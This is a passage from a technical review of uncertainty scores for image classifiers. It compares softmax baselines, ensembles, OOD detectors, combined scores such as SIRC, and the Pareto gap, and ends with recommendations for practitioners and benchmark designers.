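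In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six collections of medical images, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photos of the retina. They used the same architecture and regularization for every score, and the same trained network where possible. No score consistently beat the softmax baseline at catching errors. They repeated part of the comparison with two other architectures and got the same result.

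Some of the other scores won on individual datasets. TrustScore, which compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class, worked well on several datasets but did much worse on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's features separated the classes less clearly.

Bernhardt and colleagues also warn against choosing an error detector by its results on other tasks. Several of the methods they tested had previously beaten the softmax baseline at OOD detection or calibration, but that advantage didn't carry over to catching errors. Their study therefore supports the baseline as a default only for catching errors. The benchmarks of 2024 and 2026 fit this, since a single network did well at abstaining in both but poorly at OOD detection.

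### Choosing a default by its shortfall

A default for several tasks should do reasonably well on all of them. BatchEnsemble, a low-compute ensemble with shared weights, is a good candidate in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Paplhám and colleagues. Their results table has nine task columns: near-OOD detection, far-OOD detection, active learning, and selective prediction and regret under three losses each. BatchEnsemble doesn't rank first in any column, but it is the only one of the fourteen methods that never ranks below seventh. The deep ensemble comes closest, with a worst rank of eighth, and it ranks first in two columns.

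Ranks don't show how much a user loses by choosing the default, though. A more useful quantity is the shortfall, the gap between a method's result on a task and the best result on that task. If $x_{m,t}$ is the result of method $m$ on task $t$ and $b_t$ is the best result, then

$$s_{m,t} = |x_{m,t} - b_t|, \qquad \text{worst}_m = \max_t s_{m,t}, \qquad \text{average}_m = \sum_t w_t\,s_{m,t}$$

The weights $w_t$ add up to 1 and represent how much each task matters to the user. A cautious user who doesn't know the task in advance can pick the method whose largest shortfall on any task is smallest. A user who knows roughly how often each task will come up can pick the method with the smallest weighted average shortfall. The table shows both rules applied to the nine columns, with equal weights.

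| Method | Worst rank | Worst shortfall | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 7 | 0.416 | 0.18 |
| Deep ensemble | 8 | 0.437 | 0.20 |
| SWAG | 12 | 0.230 | 0.10 |
| Evidential | 13 | 0.119 | 0.03 |
| DDU | 13 | 0.421 | 0.15 |

The evidential network has the smallest shortfall by both rules. It ranks thirteenth on regret under the Brier score, but its area is only 0.119 worse than the best. BatchEnsemble ranks fourth on selective prediction under the log score, but its area is 0.416 worse than the evidential network's.

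The evidential network is still not a good default for everyone, because its accuracy is low and the normalized areas measure only the score. Its shortfall on the raw regret area under the log score is 0.70, compared with 0.05 for BatchEnsemble and 0.02 for the deep ensemble. Someone choosing a whole system would probably be better off with one of the ensembles.

Comparing shortfalls across tasks also requires a common scale. An AUROC shortfall of 0.1 is a fifth of the distance from a random ordering to a perfect one, while a normalized-area shortfall of 0.1 is a tenth. If the AUROC shortfalls are doubled to correct for this, the evidential network still has the smallest worst-case shortfall. The accuracy used for active learning has no such natural scale. Weighting the columns equally also favours methods that are good at selective prediction and regret, because these two closely related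 tasks fill six of the nine columns.

When methods score close together, a low-ranked method performs almost as well as the best one. Laplace is sixth on regret under the Brier score with a shortfall of 0.041, while SWAG is second on selective prediction under the log score with a shortfall of 0.230. Ranks matter even less for correctness prediction on ImageNet, where most methods were nearly tied.

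A default method chosen on one benchmark may not do well on another. MC dropout was near the top on every metric in the 2024 rank table, but neither of its two versions ranks above fifth in any of these nine columns.

### When a specialist is worth having

Someone who prefers specialized methods can reply that the gaps between methods are often large on OOD detection. On the DCIC datasets, for example, average OOD AUROCs ranged from 0.50 for MFVI to 0.92 for DDU. With a gap that large, the choice of method could determine whether a detector is useful.

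A specialized OOD detector can do much better than the softmax score on some inputs and much worse on others. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and set each score's threshold to keep 95% of the correct predictions. The top softmax probability then let through 57% of random-noise images, while ViM, an OOD detector that uses both logits and features, let through only 0.3%. But ViM let through more photos from new classes similar to the training classes (80% vs. 60%) and more of the classifier's own mistakes (78% vs. 52%).

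Many users want to reject both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. The relevant AUROC for them is a weighted average of the AUROCs for separating each group from correct predictions. Each group's weight is its share of the inputs that should be rejected. The softmax score has AUROCs of 0.904 for mistakes and 0.910 for unfamiliar inputs, averaged over nine collections. ViM has 0.806 and 0.923.

The classifier misclassifies 19% of familiar photos. With these values, ViM has a better combined AUROC than the softmax score only if there are more than about 1.4 unfamiliar inputs for every familiar one. If all the unfamiliar inputs are noise, the break-even point falls to about 0.18 unfamiliar inputs for every familiar one. So a specialist is a good choice if the user expects many unfamiliar inputs of a kind it detects well, and otherwise the softmax score is safer.

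Xia and Bouganis also explain why better OOD detection can make a score worse at catching errors. An OOD test counts misclassified photos of familiar classes as familiar, so a detector can improve its result by assigning them lower uncertainty. But this makes them harder to tell from correct predictions. That is why the energy score, which is computed from the logits, did better than the softmax score at OOD detection on photos of plants and animals, even though it was no better at separating unfamiliar photos from correct predictions.

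### Combining scores

Xia and Bouganis propose a way to add information about unfamiliar inputs to a softmax score without losing much of its ability to catch errors. Their method, SIRC, starts with a softmax uncertainty $u$, such as the entropy. It also needs a feature score $f$, which should be lower for unfamiliar inputs. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $f$ on familiar data, the combined uncertainty is

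$$U = u\left(1 + e^{-(f-a)/\sigma}\right), \qquad a = \mu - 3\sigma$$

For an input with an average feature score, the factor in brackets is 1.05, so the combined score is almost the same as the softmax score. The factor rises to 2 for an input three standard deviations below the mean and to 8.4 for one five standard deviations below. Most of the familiar inputs therefore stay in nearly the same order, while an input with very unusual features moves towards the uncertain end of the ranking.

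The table shows the share of inputs that each score wrongly accepts at the same 95% threshold, so lower is better. The residual measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data.

| Score | Classifier's mistakes | Unfamiliar inputs, average | Noise | Similar new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 52% | 43% | 57% | 60% |
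| Softmax entropy | 54% | 38% | 52% | 58% |
| Residual | 96% | 79% | 21% | 97% |
| ViM | 78% | 38% | 0.3% | 80% |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 54% | 30% | 5% | 59% |

SIRC combines most of the advantages of entropy and the residual. It catches mistakes as well as entropy does and lets through far less noise, even though the residual is useless for catching mistakes. Across three architectures, the four versions of SIRC lost less than 0.002 in AUROC on mistakes. On new classes similar to the training classes, where the residual doesn't help either, SIRC is about as good as entropy alone.

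Because SIRC multiplies $u$ by a factor, it can do little to flag an unfamiliar input that the network classifies with very high confidence. If the network classifies a truck as a dog with 99.99% confidence, one minus the top probability is 0.0001, and a factor of 8.4 raises this only to 0.00084.

Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport*, combine any number of scores in a more general way. They first compute several scores for each image in a set of familiar images, without needing labels. They then match these lists of scores to points from a simple reference distribution, keeping the total squared distance small. A new input's list maps to a point in the same space, and that point's distance from the origin is the final uncertainty. To stop the map from pulling extreme inputs back towards the middle, they add artificial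 points at five times the largest familiar scores.

In the main example, one minus the top softmax probability works well only for catching errors, and the Mahalanobis score works well only for OOD detection. The combined score does well on both, but it still ranks all inputs in a single order, so it has to compromise. An ambiguous photo of an animal and a photo of a truck that the network classifies as a dog with high confidence may get the same combined uncertainty, although the user might want to retake the first photo and discard the second.

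Another option is to use two scores, each with its own threshold. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept a prediction only if the input looks familiar enough by one score and the prediction looks reliable enough by the other. They judge the system by its best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are right, with every unfamiliar input counting as wrong. Recall is the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly.

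Using two scores worked better than using one on OpenOOD, a standard collection of OOD tests. The improvement was clear on far-OOD inputs but marginal on near-OOD inputs, just as SIRC helped with noise but not with similar classes. Part of the advantage is automatic, because the best pair of thresholds can't do worse than the best single threshold on either score when a user can set the other threshold so low that it rejects nothing. Li, Sha and colleagues also pick the best pair on the test data, including the unfamiliar images, so a user who has to set thresholds in advance should expect a smaller gain.

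Combined scores have also worked outside image classification. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) pairs an OOD detector with the top softmax probability on recordings of brain activity. Rejecting inputs by softmax probability improved accuracy on familiar recordings, but only the OOD detector effectively protected against unfamiliar ones. The combination had the best accuracy in both settings. All the unfamiliar recordings were made by resampling the signal, so the result might not hold for other kinds of distortion.

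### Can one model supply separate scores?

Many methods already produce aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty, so a user who wants one model for several tasks can switch between these scores instead of adding a feature score. Switching sometimes helps a lot, as it did for the deep ensemble on the regret task under 0/1 loss. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) also reports an illustrative test on CIFAR-100 in which the top softmax probability was the better score for abstaining, while mutual information was better for detecting photos from CIFAR-10.

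Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that a model's aleatoric and epistemic scores differ enough for this to work in general. Besides the rank correlations of at least 0.78 on ImageNet, they found correlations of at least 0.93 on CIFAR-10 for eleven of the twelve methods that produce a distribution of predictions. They conclude that the standard formulas do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

They accept that some correlation is unavoidable. ImageNet has relatively few ambiguous photos, so networks also learn less about them. To estimate this effect, they correlated the entropy of the human labels with the models' epistemic uncertainty, calculated with a different formula, and got at most 0.45. Two useful scores for ImageNet can also be nearly unrelated. The Mahalanobis score and the softmax baseline have a rank correlation of 0.15.

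Paplhám and colleagues object that the true aleatoric and epistemic parts may themselves be strongly correlated. If a network makes its worst mistakes on ambiguous images, both parts are high for the same images, and perfect estimates of them would be highly correlated too. On CIFAR-10H, the true parts have a rank correlation of 0.87 under the log score, but the correlation varies a lot between datasets.

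| Dataset | Trained on single labels | Trained on annotator distributions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.87 | – |
| Plankton | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| MiceBone | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Treeversity#6 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Pig | 0.12 | −0.16 |

The objection is convincing for CIFAR-10H, but it doesn't show that the formulas work. On the Pig dataset, the true parts are almost unrelated, so highly correlated estimates there would be a real error. The correlation also depends on the loss, and is only 0.22 on CIFAR-10H under 0/1 loss. The correct value for ImageNet is hard to determine because the 0.45 from Mucsányi and colleagues uses the models' estimates of epistemic uncertainty, not the true regret.

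A low correlation isn't proof of a good pair of scores either, because two columns of random numbers are also uncorrelated. Testing each score on the task it should suit is more informative. Jaeger and colleagues tested MC dropout this way. As theory predicts, its aleatoric score was generally better than its epistemic score on ordinary test images. But the epistemic score wasn't better on shifted images, where it should have had the advantage.

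### The Pareto gap

Paplhám and colleagues propose a more direct test of whether a method's two estimates are useful together. It covers the family of tasks described earlier, in which the user limits both the average loss and the average regret. The best scores for these tasks are weighted sums of the true aleatoric part and the regret. They give the optimal trade-offs between coverage, loss and regret, where no selection of inputs can improve one without making another worse.

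The Pareto gap measures how close a method can get to these trade-offs with weighted sums of its own two estimates. The distance from each optimal trade-off to the nearest one the method can reach includes only the quantities in which the method is worse. The gap is the average of these distances divided by the same average for a random ordering, so 0 is optimal and 1 is random.

For example, suppose that an optimal selection keeps 80% of the inputs and reduces the average loss to 50% and the average regret to 40% of their values for all inputs. The nearest selection that a method can reach also keeps 80%, but has 60% of the loss and 50% of the regret. The distance is

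$$\sqrt{(0.6-0.5)^2 + (0.5-0.4)^2} = 0.14$$

A random ordering doesn't reduce the average loss or regret at any coverage, so its best result is at full coverage, where its distance is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.6^2} = 0.78$. If this were the only trade-off, the Pareto gap would be $0.14/0.78 = 0.18$.

Combining the two estimates usually helps only a little. On nine of the ten datasets, the best weighted sum reduced the gap by a median of 3% to 9% across methods, compared with each method's best single score. The exception is QualityMRI, where the regret rankings are very unstable. Some methods gain more. On CIFAR-10H, DDU's gap falls by 17%, from 0.318 to 0.264, perhaps because its feature density and softmax entropy contain different information. These figures are optimistic because Paplhám and colleagues chose the weights using the test images.

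The gains may be small for two reasons. On most of the datasets, loss and regret rank the images almost identically, so one good score is almost optimal for the whole family of tasks and a second could hardly help. On Pig and Treeversity#6, loss and regret clearly differ and two good estimates could help, but current estimates reduce the median gap by only 4% and 9%. The remaining gaps are 0.40 and 0.28, so the methods are still far from optimal.

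The Pareto gap doesn't cover OOD detection or active learning, so it isn't evidence against scores like SIRC. The results for SIRC suggest that a second score helps most when it adds information the class probabilities lack. Splitting the same predictions into aleatoric and epistemic parts often adds little.

### What practitioners and benchmark designers should do

A practitioner should first decide what the system will do with an uncertain input. If the only aim is to catch errors on familiar data, the top softmax probability, computed in 64-bit precision, is a good place to start. It should be replaced only with a method that does better on the practitioner's own data. If the user needs accurate probabilities, temperature scaling can improve them.

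If unfamiliar inputs are likely, the practitioner should add a feature score, either through a formula like SIRC or with its own threshold. A separate threshold is better when mistakes and unfamiliar inputs call for different responses. Labelled familiar data is enough to set a threshold that keeps 95% of correct predictions. Finding out how many unfamiliar inputs get through requires testing several kinds, including some not used in tuning.

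For choosing images to label, any more complicated score should beat random choice and the margin between the top two probabilities, which both take little compute. If the task is unknown, the practitioner can list the likely tasks, weight them and pick the method with the smallest weighted shortfall. The comparison should include accuracy and running time, since the best score may come from a poor or slow classifier.

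Benchmark designers should publish every method's result on every task, because readers can't tell from ranks or a correlation matrix how far a method falls short of the best one. They should report results both with one score per method for all tasks and with the most suitable score for each task. The comparison should include combined scores such as SIRC alongside the softmax baseline.

Benchmarks should also include tests that mix correct predictions, mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis found that the relative performance of scores depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs, their type and the relative penalty for accepting them, so designers should vary all three. They should choose weights and thresholds on held-out data separate from the test images. To test whether separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates are useful, they need more datasets that have several labels per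 image and in which ranking the images by loss gives a different order from ranking them by regret.
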